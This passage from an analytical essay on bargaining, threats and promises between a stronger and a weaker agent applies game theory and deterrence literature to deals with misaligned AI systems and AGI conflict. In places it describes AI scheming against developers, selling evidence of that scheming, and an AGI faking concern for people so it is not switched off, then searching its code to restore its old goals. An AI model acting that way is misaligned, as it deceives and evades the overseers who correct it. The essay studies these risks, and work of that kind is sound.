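Redwood Research restricts the proposal to AI systems with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining much control. A system with good prospects of taking over might ignore any offer, or accept only a large share of the future. The group also guesses that most misaligned AI systems would have goals unrelated to human values, not opposed to them, so a deal would mainly require giving up resources.

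Negotiating is riskier for the AI than for the company. If the talks fail, the company may have learned that the AI is misaligned, while the AI will by default forget that they took place. The AI may therefore refuse to talk. A very generous offer might make up for this risk, but one that seems too good to be true could make the AI more suspicious.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later reply to these proposals, is more doubtful that there will be much to gain from a deal. A company doesn't have the authority to promise a share of the distant future on behalf of everyone who will live in it, and a small research group can't even promise what the company will do. There may also be little time in which a deal is useful. If AI systems improve very quickly, a company may go almost directly from controlling a system so well that it needs no deal to facing one that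 would demand more than the company can offer.

The reply also considers an early AI that wants to be a sadistic dictator over digital minds. A deal with it would take power from later AI systems and give some to an agent with worse values. People might reasonably prefer a higher risk of losing control to a later AI with less terrible goals. According to the reply, people probably won't know enough about either system's values to decide on this basis. Settling with any weaker agent that enjoys cruelty carries a similar risk, because it could go on being cruel in the territory it keeps. The winner could instead offer comforts that the loser can't use to hurt anyone, but these will be enough only if the loser cares about something besides hurting others.

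*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon, with payments that the company can't take back, because neither side can easily trust the other. In the 40-day example, the stronger agent could pay slightly more than 1 at the end of each day on which the weaker agent does no harm. Neither side would then have to trust the other for more than a day. But the weaker agent might spend the payments on improving its chances in the contest.

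There is little evidence on how AI systems respond to such offers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of deceiving the people who set them. They offered to back its objections with donations of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and they paid the $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than offering to take the objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The model seems to have responded to being heard, which is easy for a developer to offer, so the result reveals little about what a determined opponent would accept.

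The same 2026 article describes how payment could backfire. Suppose a company offers $5,000 for every piece of evidence that an AI has schemed against it. The AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it to the company, so an offer meant to end the misconduct would encourage more of it.

### How the power to harm raises the price

The main objection to settling is that if the stronger agent rewards the weaker one for restraint, the ability to do harm becomes valuable, and other agents have a reason to acquire it.

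In 1953 the mathematician John Nash published a model of bargaining in which each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail and binds itself to do it. These threats fix the *disagreement point*, the pair of payoffs that the two sides would get without a deal. They then share whatever they gain by agreeing. If they can transfer payoffs one for one, they split the gain equally, and each side's payoff is

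½ × (total to divide + its own disagreement payoff − the other side's disagreement payoff).

Suppose two sides have 100 to divide and would both get nothing without a deal. Each then receives 50. Now suppose one side has a weapon that would make the other side lose 60 and itself lose 10. If it threatens to use the weapon unless they reach a deal, the payoffs without a deal become −10 for the armed side and −60 for the other. The armed side then receives ½ × (100 − 10 + 60) = 75, and the other side receives 25. The armed side gains 25 from the threat without using the weapon, even though using it would leave both sides worse off.

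Under this rule, a threat is worth making whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side that makes it. If a weapon did 200 of damage while its owner still lost only 10 by using it, the owner's payoff would rise to 145, so the other side would have to hand over the whole 100 and another 45. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a forum post by the user Diffractor, points out that such a rule encourages everyone to invent ever nastier ways of hurting one another to do better in negotiations, rather than to use them.

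A promise of 45 was enough to make stopping worthwhile for the weaker agent, but an equal split of the gain from a deal would require the stronger agent to give up almost five times as much. Without a deal, the 40 days of harm give the weaker agent 40 and the stronger one −400. If the harm stops, their payoffs total zero, so the weaker agent receives ½ × (0 + 40 + 400) = 220. If the weaker agent found a method that caused ten times the suffering and gave it no more pleasure, it would receive 2,020.

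The winner's own threats also affect the settlement. If it could impose a loss of 60 on the weaker agent while losing 5 itself, what it concedes in the settlement would fall from 220 to 192.5. Both sides therefore have a reason to prepare ways to hurt each other before they bargain. Even if they always agree, they will have spent resources on these preparations, and the means to do harm would still exist if the talks broke down by mistake.

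### Whether a payment is trade or extortion

The objection has less force if the payment is a trade rather than extortion, which depends on what the weaker agent would do if nobody could pay it. An agent that enjoys the 40 days of harm would inflict it anyway, so paying it to stop leaves both sides better off than they would be without a deal. If the agent loses something by causing harm and would do so only to collect a payment, its demand is extortion.

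So by this test, an agent that sincerely loves cruelty has a better claim to a settlement than one that is only pretending. This uncomfortable result gives an extortionist a reason to look sincere. The extortionist might do some harm before making any demand, or encourage real hatred among its followers so that its threats are no longer a bluff. If the stronger agent can't tell the two kinds apart, it has to settle with both or neither.

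An agent can sometimes judge from the costs whether extortion is likely to work, and *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests three ratios for doing so. The table applies them to Alice's demand for $1,000 from Bob, first with only her button and then with his counterthreat added.

| Ratio | Alice's button only | With Bob's button | Extortion works best if the ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|
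| Alice's possible gain to her possible loss | 1,000 / 500 = 2 | 1,000 / 2,500 = 0.4 | above 1 |
| Bob's cost of giving in to his extra loss from refusing | 1,000 / 9,000 = 0.11 | 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 | below 1 |
| Harm to Bob to harm to Alice | 10,000 / 500 = 20 | 11,000 / 2,500 = 4.4 | above 1 |

Even with Bob's button, the ratio of harms stays well above 1, and refusing has become slightly more dangerous for him. The first ratio protects him, because Alice now risks $2,500 to gain $1,000. The post argues that one unfavourable ratio can be enough to make extortion unattractive, and gives the Cold War as an example. Neither side could sensibly demand money by threatening to drop a nuclear bomb, despite the enormous damage it would do, because the other side could retaliate with its own.

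Bob could also punish Alice for making the threat, even if she never carries it out. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, people accept retaliation more readily than extortion mainly because most of them benefit from living among others who expect retaliation.

The ratios apply only if carrying out a threat leaves the agent that made it worse off, so they give no reason to expect an agent that enjoys causing harm to back down unless the other side can punish it.

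A payment may also do harm beyond the money lost, because other agents learn that threats work. This is one reason for the United States' public policy of refusing to pay ransoms to terrorists. A government might value a hostage's life at far more than $1 million and still refuse to pay that amount if doing so would lead to more kidnappings. *Factors of extortion scenarios* favours never paying, because of the consequences rather than on principle. It notes that all the major Western powers signed a commitment not to pay, but only the United States and the United Kingdom have kept it.

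Refusal is easier to sustain if many potential victims refuse together. Suppose Alice's button would destroy $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 of Bob's. If she can threaten them one at a time and nobody helps the others, she may get money from all of them. If all ten retaliate whenever she attacks one, she has much less to gain from each threat but as much to lose as before. However, each of the ten would prefer to leave the retaliation to the others.

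### Bargains that give threats no reward

Some researchers have tried to change the rules of bargaining so that weapons would no longer improve anyone's share. Diffractor proposes restricting the disagreement point, which is what each side would do if the talks failed, to the action that would then be best for that side, given what the other would do. The side that could inflict a loss of 60 by losing 10 itself would have no reason to do so once talks had failed. Its threat would therefore no longer count, and the 100 would again be split equally.

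This restriction protects against extortion, but not against an agent that wants to do harm. The weaker agent's best fallback is to use all 40 days, because that gains it 40. It still requires 220 to settle. Several fallbacks may also meet the condition, and Diffractor has no fully satisfactory way to choose among them.

Readers of the post raised two further objections. First, an agent that could choose its whole policy in advance might sensibly commit to a harsh fallback, because doing so would get it a better deal. Second, if only sincere threats count, agents have an extra reason to change their own preferences before bargaining begins. By learning to enjoy harm, an agent could make an empty threat sincere, and it would then count under the rule.

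The *ROSE value*, a later proposal, deals better with the weaker agent's 40 days. It imagines that one side acts first and that the other then does whatever is best for itself, unless the first pays it to do something else. The first side offers just enough for the other to choose whatever makes their combined payoff largest. What the first side can extract in this way is

the largest combined payoff it can bring about − the most the other side could get for itself.

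The calculation then gives the other side the first move. Each side receives half of the largest possible total, plus half the difference between what it could extract and what its opponent could extract.

Suppose an agreement to divide the 100 would give each side 50 before any further payments. If the side with the weapon moves first and doesn't use it, it can extract 100 − 50 = 50. If it uses the weapon, the combined payoff falls by 70 to 30, and the most the other side could get falls by 60 to −10, so it can extract only 30 + 10 = 40. The damage to the other side cancels out but the cost of 10 remains, so the side with the weapon does better by not using it, and each side's share is still 50.

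Under the same rule, the weaker agent receives 40 for giving up its last 40 days of harm, because that is what it could get for itself by continuing. The victims' suffering doesn't affect the amount. The table compares the amounts under the three rules, assuming the other side has no counterthreat.

| Harm to be prevented | Nash's variable threats | Fallback must be sincere | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
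| Alice's button: costs her 500 and Bob 10,000 | 4,750 | 0 | 0 |
| Last 40 days: worth 40 to the weaker agent, cost the stronger one 400 | 220 | 220 | 40 |
| The same 40 days, if they cost the stronger agent 4,000 | 2,020 | 2,020 | 40 |

A weaker agent facing a ROSE bargainer would gain nothing by finding crueller methods, but it would gain by coming to enjoy cruelty more. If it valued the 40 days at 80, it would receive 80.

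In the simplest case, where one side can act and the other can only pay, five conditions are enough to single out this result. First, neither side receives less than it could secure alone. Second, no possible gain is wasted. Third, duplicating an existing option changes nothing. Fourth, new options never hurt the side that can act. Fifth, an option whose only effect is to destroy the other side's payoff doesn't change the deal. People who accept the first four conditions might still reject the fifth, especially if they have such an option.

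The protection is also incomplete. The weapon in the example does the same damage whatever the other side does. A weapon that fired only if the other side refused to surrender could still improve its owner's share, because it would make refusal worse without reducing what the two sides could achieve together. The owner's gain would then depend on how much it wanted the surrender, so a more harmful weapon would not keep increasing that gain.

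All of these rules assume that the two sides know each other's payoffs and can measure them in a common currency. The two sides also need a reason to follow the same rule. A weaker agent that could get 220 under Nash's rule would not accept 40 unless the stronger agent convinced it that no larger payment was available.

Parties to a negotiation can threaten, without violence, to leave together and make their own arrangement. Ray and Vohra (2024) examine bargaining in which such threats only limit the final deal. Suppose three parties have 90 to divide, and two of them could get 50 by leaving together. An equal split already gives those two 60, so their threat changes nothing. If they could get 70, the deal would have to give them 35 each and leave the third party with 20. Under this approach, a weaker agent with allies could use its alternatives to secure a minimum share, but it would gain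 nothing from a threat worth less than what the deal already gave it.

### When to pay, refuse or threaten

For the last 40 days of harm, the stronger agent can compare its expected losses from settling and from refusing. If the weaker agent's trust is at least 0.9, settling stops the harm at a loss of 45. The expected loss from refusing is 400 multiplied by the chance that the weaker agent carries on, so refusing is better only if that chance is below about 11 per cent. The chance could well be that low for an extortionist that would lose by carrying out its threat, but it can't be for an agent that values the harm and has no other reason to stop.

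If a threat of punishment works, the winner loses nothing. If it fails, the winner loses 400 from the harm and perhaps another 5 from carrying out the punishment. The threat is therefore better than settling only if it has at least an 89 per cent chance of working. That is a demanding standard, and it rises with the harm, to about 99 per cent if the harm is 4,000.

These figures favour payment because they include only one weaker agent. If paying it led two others to make the same demand, paying all three would total 135, and a threat would be the better choice if it had at least a 67 per cent chance of working. Nine payments would total 405, more than the loss of 400 they were meant to avoid. Payment therefore makes most sense when the harm is terrible for the victims but worth little to the agent doing it, and when few others could copy its demand. Refusal is better when the agent is probably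 bluffing and others are watching. A threat is better if the stronger agent can punish severely, is very likely to win and has made both facts clear.

The stronger agent can also combine a smaller threat with a smaller promise. Suppose it threatens a punishment of 20 if the harm continues and promises a payment of 25 if the harm stops, and the weaker agent gives each a 0.9 chance of being carried out. Continuing is worth 40 − 18 = 22 and stopping is worth 22.5, so the weaker agent stops. The payment is now 25 instead of 45, so other agents have less to gain by imitating the one that received it. If the weaker agent continues anyway, the punishment is also far lighter than a threat alone would require.

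## Whether the winner would carry out its threats and promises

Every threat and promise so far would be carried out after the contest, when the loser can no longer harm or help the winner. This is why backward induction undermined the threat in the original example. The winner wouldn't accept a loss of 5 to punish harm that was already over, and the weaker agent could foresee this. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) describes critics who object to nuclear deterrence on the same grounds. They think anyone prepared to retaliate after an attack must have failed to see that retaliating would be irrational.

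A promise fails in the same way. Suppose the stronger agent promises a territory worth 45 if the weaker agent gives up its last 40 days of harm. Once the stronger agent has won, it would lose 45 and gain nothing by handing over the territory, so it keeps it. The weaker agent foresees this and carries on, and the stronger agent loses 400 when it would rather have lost 45. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes both failures in a game between an AGI and a person called Alice, who can be nice or mean to it. The AGI would like to promise her a reward for being nice or threaten to punish her for being mean. Alice believes neither, because once she has acted, the AGI will have no reason to follow through.

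If a threat works, the winner doesn't have to carry it out, but it always has to give something up to keep a promise that works. In this example, it would also give up nine times as much by keeping the promise as by punishing, so the weaker agent has more reason to doubt the promise than the threat.

### Reputation with later opponents

The winner may face other opponents. Suppose the next one could also do 100 units of harm, and the winner would lose 5 units by punishing the first. Punishment is then worthwhile if it makes the next opponent more than 5 percentage points more likely to hold back. Keeping a promise can be worthwhile for the same reason.

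In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten published a game that casts doubt on this argument. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it would cooperate with an entrant, and the competitor enters. The competitor in the 19th town knows that a price war there couldn't keep the last competitor out, so it also expects cooperation and enters. The same reasoning works back to the first town, and the chain gets 20 × 2 = 40. Yet a chain that was ready to fight in the first 17 towns would get 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91 if that kept all 17 competitors out. Even if ten of the 17 entered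 and the chain fought them all, it would get 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41. Selten accepted the backward induction as logically correct but expected well-informed people not to follow it.

Trockel (1986) notes that the formal analysis of the game doesn't support Selten's view that deterrence would work, and points to later research by Rosenthal, by Kreps and Wilson, and by Milgrom and Roberts. Deterrence can work if the competitors aren't quite sure what the chain wants. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is above a half. In the last town, only a chain that enjoys fighting would fight, so the competitor there stays out only if it thinks the chain is probably of this kind. One town earlier, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight some of the time, because it might then be mistaken for one that enjoys fighting. This doubles the chance of a price war, so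 the competitor stays out if it thinks the chance that the chain enjoys fighting is above a quarter. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson described, this threshold halves again with each earlier town. If every competitor begins by thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain enjoys fighting, the first 14 stay out.

A winner with many opponents still to come can therefore make its threats believable even if hardly anyone thinks it is vengeful. But a winner that has just beaten its last serious rival, like the chain in the 20th town, has no serious opponents left to deter. Its reputation also depends on later opponents finding out what it did and why. Miller and colleagues add that the immediate gain from breaking one's word may outweigh the value of a good reputation, and that an AGI able to rewrite its own goals would be harder to trust because it might stop caring about its reputation.

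### Binding the winner in advance

A winner that can't trust its later self to punish can give the decision to someone or something else. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, credits Schelling and other theorists of conflict with observing that someone making a threat can gain by having fewer options. The winner can pass control of the punishment to people known to be eager to inflict it, or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

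Suppose the stronger agent lets survivors of the harm decide what happens to the loser. They lose 5 by punishing but value revenge at 8, so they will go ahead. But if the threat fails at first and the stronger agent wants to offer a pardon on day 60, the weaker agent has no reason to expect mercy from the survivors. A machine that punishes all harm would also rule out a pardon, and it might act on a false report. To bind itself to a promise, the stronger agent has to give something up before the contest. For example, it could give the territory to a third party that will pass it on to the loser if the loser has stopped inflicting harm.

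The stronger agent could also change its own goals. Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI has a reason to do this if other agents' treatment of it matters, they can at least partly observe the change, and it expects the change to serve its old goals. For example, suppose the stronger agent would lose 5 by punishing, and it gives itself a dislike of leaving threats unfulfilled that is worth 10. It would then punish, because it would lose more by not punishing. By its old goals, the change saves it 100 if the threat works and loses it an extra 5 if the threat fails, so it is worthwhile if the threat has more than about a 5 per cent chance of working.

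The weaker agent then has to worry that the change is temporary. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that originally wanted only paperclips but gives itself a real concern for people so that its programmers won't switch it off. Once it is powerful enough to do as it likes, it searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that might restore its old goals, because its earlier self would have had good reason to install one. If the AGI can't easily be sure about its own code, an outsider with less time and less skill would find it much harder to be sure.

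### Whether a rational agent can follow through

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent needs any of these devices, or can simply decide to do what it threatened.

Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, since a bluff would probably leak. If the attack came, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation's leaders know they would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka argues that it can be right for them to form the intention even though it would be wrong to act on it, because the intention can deter the rival without being carried out.

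Rational and morally good leaders can't form the intention to retaliate. Intending to do something involves being disposed to do it because of one's reasons, and these leaders know that all their reasons will be against retaliating. They can pledge to retaliate, but they won't believe themselves. Kavka concludes that they may have a duty to corrupt themselves, perhaps through a programme of re-education that leaves them caring more about retribution than about innocent lives, and that leaders who were already that vengeful would be wrong to reform. Kavka answers the objection that bluffing would be easier by saying that leaders could bluff and try to corrupt themselves at the same time.

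These paradoxes concern harm to innocent people, but the difficulty of forming the intention doesn't depend on morality. A winner that would punish only the guilty has the same difficulty in sincerely intending to punish if it knows that it will lose 5 and gain nothing by doing so.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier rejects the assumption that a rational agent always does whatever is best from that moment on. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first wants help with his harvest and could offer to return the favour. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has had the help, returning it would take work and gain him nothing. If he always does whatever is best from that moment on, his neighbour will foresee this and refuse to help, and both will harvest alone.

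Gauthier answers that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. The best one open to him is to give a sincere assurance and keep it. He would do better still to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but he can't plan to do this, because the plan would make the assurance insincere. Gauthier assumes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer a poor liar. An objector might say that the farmer's reasons change once the help has arrived. Gauthier replies that a farmer who knew this would happen couldn't give the assurance sincerely.

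The stronger agent with the territory can either promise sincerely and lose 45, or make no believable promise and lose 400. On Gauthier's view, it is rational to make the promise and then keep it.

The philosopher David Lewis agrees with only half of this in *Devil's Bargains* (1984). He accepts that it may be rational to commit oneself to irrational behaviour, but denies that this makes the behaviour rational. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) groups Lewis with Kavka, who treats making a threat and carrying it out as separate questions. Dworkin sides with Gauthier in holding that a legitimate threat needs no second justification when it is carried out.

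The weaker agent can ignore much of this dispute because it needs to know only whether the winner will punish. A winner that has irrationally committed itself to punishing is as dangerous as one acting on Gauthier's principles. The dispute matters more to the stronger agent. If Gauthier is right, clear reasoning is enough to lead it to carry out its threats and promises. If Lewis is right, it needs a machine, a vengeful ally or an altered character to ensure that they are carried out.

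Gauthier's argument is also stronger for promises than for threats. The stronger agent is still 355 better off than with no deal after giving up 45 to keep its promise, but carrying out a failed threat leaves it with a loss of 105, which is 5 more than if it had made no threat. Gauthier defended nuclear retaliation in 1984, but ten years later his theory supported keeping assurances and no longer supported carrying out failed threats. Brams and Kilgour thought the earlier theory made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed the retaliation.

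### Agents that predict each other

The question changes if the weaker agent can predict what the winner will do, for instance from its code or past decisions. A stronger agent might decide afresh after victory, or it might keep to the policy it would have chosen before the harm began, whatever has happened since. Writers on LessWrong call the second kind of agent *updateless*.

Suppose the stronger agent is certain to win, and the weaker agent reads its policy correctly 90 per cent of the time and acts on that reading. A stronger agent that decides afresh after winning never punishes, so it loses 100 whenever the weaker agent reads its policy correctly, or 90 on average. A stronger agent that keeps a policy of punishing harm loses 105 whenever the weaker agent misreads that policy, or 10.5 on average. Keeping the policy is better for the stronger agent if the weaker agent reads it correctly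 more than about 51 per cent of the time.

This weakens the usual objection to Roko's basilisk, which assumes that the AI would decide afresh whether to carry out its threat. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2014 but raised another objection. A blackmailer would prefer to have its victims believe in the torture without using any resources to carry it out. A victim would need to know the blackmailer extremely well to be sure it would follow through, and Yudkowsky doubted that any human knows enough about a future AI.

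The weaker agent can also choose a policy in advance, and the obvious one is to ignore threats. If the stronger agent sees that the weaker one will use the whole harm window whatever the penalty, it has no reason to adopt a policy of punishing, which would leave it 5 worse off and deter nothing. In Miller and colleagues' story about the paperclip AGI, the AGI protects itself against blackmail by giving itself an enormous dislike of ever yielding.

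Being easy to read can therefore help the weaker agent. If the stronger agent can inspect the weaker one but is too complicated for the weaker one to understand, it can see that the weaker agent refuses to respond to threats, but the weaker agent can't see the stronger agent's determination to punish.

### The rush to commit first

In this table, each cell gives the weaker agent's payoff and then the stronger agent's. The stronger agent is again certain to win.

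| | Stronger agent decides afresh | Stronger agent has committed itself to punish harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent responds to threats | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Weaker agent has committed itself to ignore threats | 100, −100 | −100, −105 |

The weaker agent does best to refrain if it knows that the stronger one has already committed itself. If the weaker agent commits itself first and the stronger one knows it, the stronger one does best not to make a threat. If each commits itself without knowing about the other's commitment, both get their worst result in the table.

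A commitment to ignore threats helps the weaker agent only if the stronger agent sees it in time. Suppose the stronger agent will commit itself to punish unless it has already seen the weaker agent's commitment. The weaker agent then gets 100 if the stronger agent sees its commitment in time and −100 if not, compared with 0 if it responds to threats. So it should commit itself if it thinks the chance of being seen in time is above a half. If the stronger agent has seen no commitment, it should commit itself to punish unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that the weaker agent has secretly committed itself to ignore threats.

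*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences threaten anyone who might give in, and give in to threats they believe. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins. Each agent gains by committing early, before it has thought carefully, although all would be better off if everyone learned more first. "Early" refers to the order in which agents learn of one another's commitments, which may differ from the order in which they made them.

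Kokotajlo gives the example of two AGIs that each decide to resist bullies and punish them severely. Each treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds what a bargaining formula allows, but they use different formulas. When they meet years later, each makes a demand it considers fair, and they end up in an all-out war. The same could happen between a winner that regards its punishment as justice and a loser that regards it as extortion.

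One objection is that people seldom carry out terrible threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could bind itself permanently by changing its code, whereas a toddler who threatens to hold her breath until she gets candy can't carry out the threat. Some AGIs might also be harder to retaliate against than people, or have less use for a good reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. An agent has a reason to think before making a drastic commitment, and nobody has shown that the pressure to hurry would usually be stronger.

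### Whether capable AI systems would still fight

More advanced agents might have better ways of proving what they will do. Clifton considers two in the part on the causes of conflict in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022). Each AGI could let the other inspect a copy of itself, or the two could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If an AGI has a weakness it needs to hide, copies of both sides could inspect each other in private and report back only what a deal requires.

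Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might still fight. Building a successor that others can understand might take so long that an AGI fell dangerously behind its rivals. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could build such successors. And two very complex civilisations might be unable to learn how willing the other was to fight without running simulations that use enormous resources.

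Better proof wouldn't stop agents from making incompatible commitments before they had learned about each other. Clifton suggests they could attach a fallback to each commitment, so that if two commitments clashed, the agents would try a second bargaining procedure, and then a third. An agent would have to think of this remedy before making its first commitment.

A partial improvement in credibility could even make things worse. Suppose a threat isn't worth making if only half its targets would believe it, but is worth making if nine in ten would. Once credibility rises that far, many agents start making a threat that nobody made before, and the tenth of their targets who don't believe it refuse and are harmed.

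Nobody has shown how an agent inspecting a copy would know that the copy was genuine. When a reader of Clifton's post raised this problem, the reply conceded that the case for optimism can be overstated, and that research on agents that read each other's code generally assumes that the code is authentic. AGIs might find a way to check this, or they might find new ways to cheat. Other readers pointed out that a copy might realise that it was in a simulation and behave accordingly, and that an AGI could show honest code on one computer while keeping different versions elsewhere. A trusted third party could run the AGI on its own server and record every change, but both sides would first have to agree on whom to trust.

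Even a perfect copy shows the weaker agent only how the stronger agent would behave now. Once the stronger agent has won, it will control its own code and perhaps the third party's server as well, so it could change how it behaves.

### A bad outcome held up by punishment

Even if a winner could make its threats completely believable, it might not use them to prevent harm. *Hell is game theory folk theorems*, a 2023 forum post by the user jessicata, begins with a proposal that people who succeed in building a safe AGI should punish those who had made success less likely. The post counters this proposal with a game in which punishment keeps everyone in misery.

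A hundred prisoners each have a dial they can set anywhere from 30 to 100. The temperature they all feel is the average of the settings, in degrees Celsius, and each wants it as low as possible. They play one round every ten seconds, forever, and their bodies never wear out. They would be comfortable if they all chose 30, but they all follow a rule that requires a setting of 99. If anyone chooses less than the required setting, the requirement for the next round is 100. Otherwise it is 99.

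A prisoner who sets the dial to 30 while the others choose 99 lowers the average to 98.31, a gain of 0.69 degrees. In the next round everyone chooses 100, which is 1 degree worse than usual, so a patient prisoner loses by disobeying once. If a prisoner keeps the dial at 30 forever, the other 99 keep choosing 100 and the temperature settles at 99.3 degrees. Refusing to join in the punishment doesn't help either, because it lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees for one round but brings another round at 100. No prisoner can do better by changing only their own plan, so this is an equilibrium.

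The game illustrates a group of results called *folk theorems*. When very patient players repeat a game forever, almost any achievable average payoffs can occur in an equilibrium if each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves when everyone else tries to minimize their payoff. The post argues that adding new ways to punish lowers what each player can guarantee, which makes more bad equilibria possible without adding good ones. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can already support cooperation by withdrawing it from anyone who cheats. This is a good reason to prefer withdrawal to new punishments where it is available. But a weaker agent that expects no dealings with the winner after its defeat has no future cooperation to lose.

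The main reply is that the equilibrium at 99 degrees is too fragile to worry about. An equilibrium only requires that no player could gain by changing plans alone. If two prisoners set their dials to 30 and keep them there, the temperature is 98.6 even when all the others punish them, so both are immediately better off and others have good reason to join them. Game theorists call an equilibrium *strong* if no group of players could gain by changing plans together, and this one is not strong. Readers also saw no reason to expect one of the worst equilibria, since the prisoners all want the same thing and there are equilibria at every temperature from 30 up to almost 99.3.

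*Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a response to the post, agrees that the original version is not robust. The arithmetic supports its title by showing that a moderately bad rule can be harder to escape than a terrible one. If the rule is 98 degrees, it takes three rebels to bring the average below that. At 65 degrees it takes 51, because 50 rebels at 30 and 50 punishers at 100 average exactly 65.

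The rule that keeps the prisoners punishing could also make the winner's threat credible. Suppose the winner's allies would impose a loss of 10 on it for letting a cruel loser go free. The winner would then accept a loss of 5 to punish the loser, provided the allies expected similar losses if they failed to enforce the rule. But the same arrangement could just as easily force the winner to punish a loser that had done no harm. One reader of jessicata's post compared the game to honour killings, in which parents kill their own children partly because they expect others to punish them if they don't.

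## What sides facing defeat in war have done to civilians

The examples so far have used invented payoffs, but political scientists have studied how real armies and rebel groups treated civilians as they grew weaker and then lost. If expecting defeat leads to early harm, violence against civilians should increase as a side's prospects get worse.

An increase in attacks on civilians as defeat nears wouldn't reveal the motive. Once a side is sure to lose, it has no reason to continue if it was attacking civilians in order to win, but it may continue until the war ends if it wants people to suffer. Researchers also rarely know what leaders expected, so they usually measure how weak a side was or how badly its war was going, which tests the claim only indirectly.

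### Governments in long wars

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, asked why governments so often attack civilians even though laws and moral norms forbid it and many people doubt that it works. He analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found support for two explanations. One is desperation in a war of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down. The other is the wish to conquer and keep territory.

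In the first explanation, a long war with heavy losses makes a government more anxious to win and to lose fewer of its own soldiers. Starving or bombing enemy civilians lets it keep fighting with fewer losses and might force the enemy to give up. Downes's main example is the British blockade that starved Germany during the First World War.

Britain won that war. A government can be desperate because victory is taking too long, even if it doesn't expect to lose. The British case therefore supports the claim that governments under pressure treat civilians worse, but it isn't an example of a weaker agent doing harm before its defeat.

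The second explanation is that an invader planning to keep a territory may kill or expel the people who live there because they threaten its army now and could rebel later. This motive has little to do with defeat, since only a side confident of holding the land needs to worry about future rebellions there.

In a later article, *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007), Downes found that democracies kill more civilians when they fight wars of attrition, and that in these wars they kill about as many as autocracies do, or perhaps more. So a government doesn't have to be cruel or lawless to turn to desperate violence. Leaders who answer to voters may be especially keen to spare their own soldiers.

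The main weakness of Downes's data is how they measure attacks on civilians. According to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), the data cover 100 wars and record whether each government targeted civilians as a yes or no. A war counts as a yes if it included indiscriminate bombardment of cities, starvation blockades or sieges, massacres, or forced relocation. A single yes for a whole war doesn't show whether the attacks began before or after the government began losing. Sieges are also a form of attrition, so some of the connection between attrition and attacks on civilians may come from the definitions.

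Death counts are also uncertain. *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's later book in The Wilson Quarterly, points out that nobody knows the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million. It also questions his use of "civilian" and "noncombatant" as synonyms, since many civilians fight and some soldiers, such as doctors, don't.

### Rebels that are weak or losing

Rebel groups usually depend on local people for food, recruits and silence. Wood (2010) argues in *Rebel capability and strategic violence against civilians* that a group can secure this support with benefits, such as protection, or with violence. A weak group has more reason to attack civilians because it has too little to offer them, whereas a strong group can offer benefits and punish only the people who work against it.

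Suppose a villager would gain 10 by informing on the rebels. A strong group provides protection worth 12, which the villager would lose by informing, so the group doesn't need to make threats. A weak group's protection is worth only 4, so to keep the villager quiet it also has to threaten an expected harm of more than 6.

Wood's explanation concerns weakness, but a weak group isn't necessarily losing. A band of 200 fighters may be at the start of a successful rebellion. Violence could also cause weakness, because a group that murders villagers may stay small for that reason. Wood adds that how the government fights the rebels affects the relationship.

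Battle losses are a better sign of worsening prospects, because researchers can follow the same group before and after a defeat. In *Battle Losses and Rebel Violence* (2007), the political scientist Lisa Hultman linked such losses to attacks on civilians. On this account, rebels who can't hurt the army enough attack the people it is supposed to protect, which makes continuing the war more damaging for the government. These attacks are still meant to influence the outcome, so they should stop if the rebels lose all hope of a concession.

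*From Loss to Looting?* (2014) points out that losses could increase or reduce violence, and uses a model of bargaining between rebels and civilians to show how they might increase it. A group that has just suffered severe losses urgently needs supplies and may take them by force. But it also has fewer fighters to send into villages and may need the villagers' goodwill more than before.

Whether a defeated group robs civilians could depend on what it has lost. Suppose it has 1,000 fighters and 1,000 rations. If a raid destroys half of the rations and kills 100 fighters, the other 900 are short of 400 rations and have a strong reason to rob civilians. If a battle kills half of the fighters and destroys 100 rations, the survivors have 400 more rations than they need, so the defeat gives them no new reason to rob anyone.

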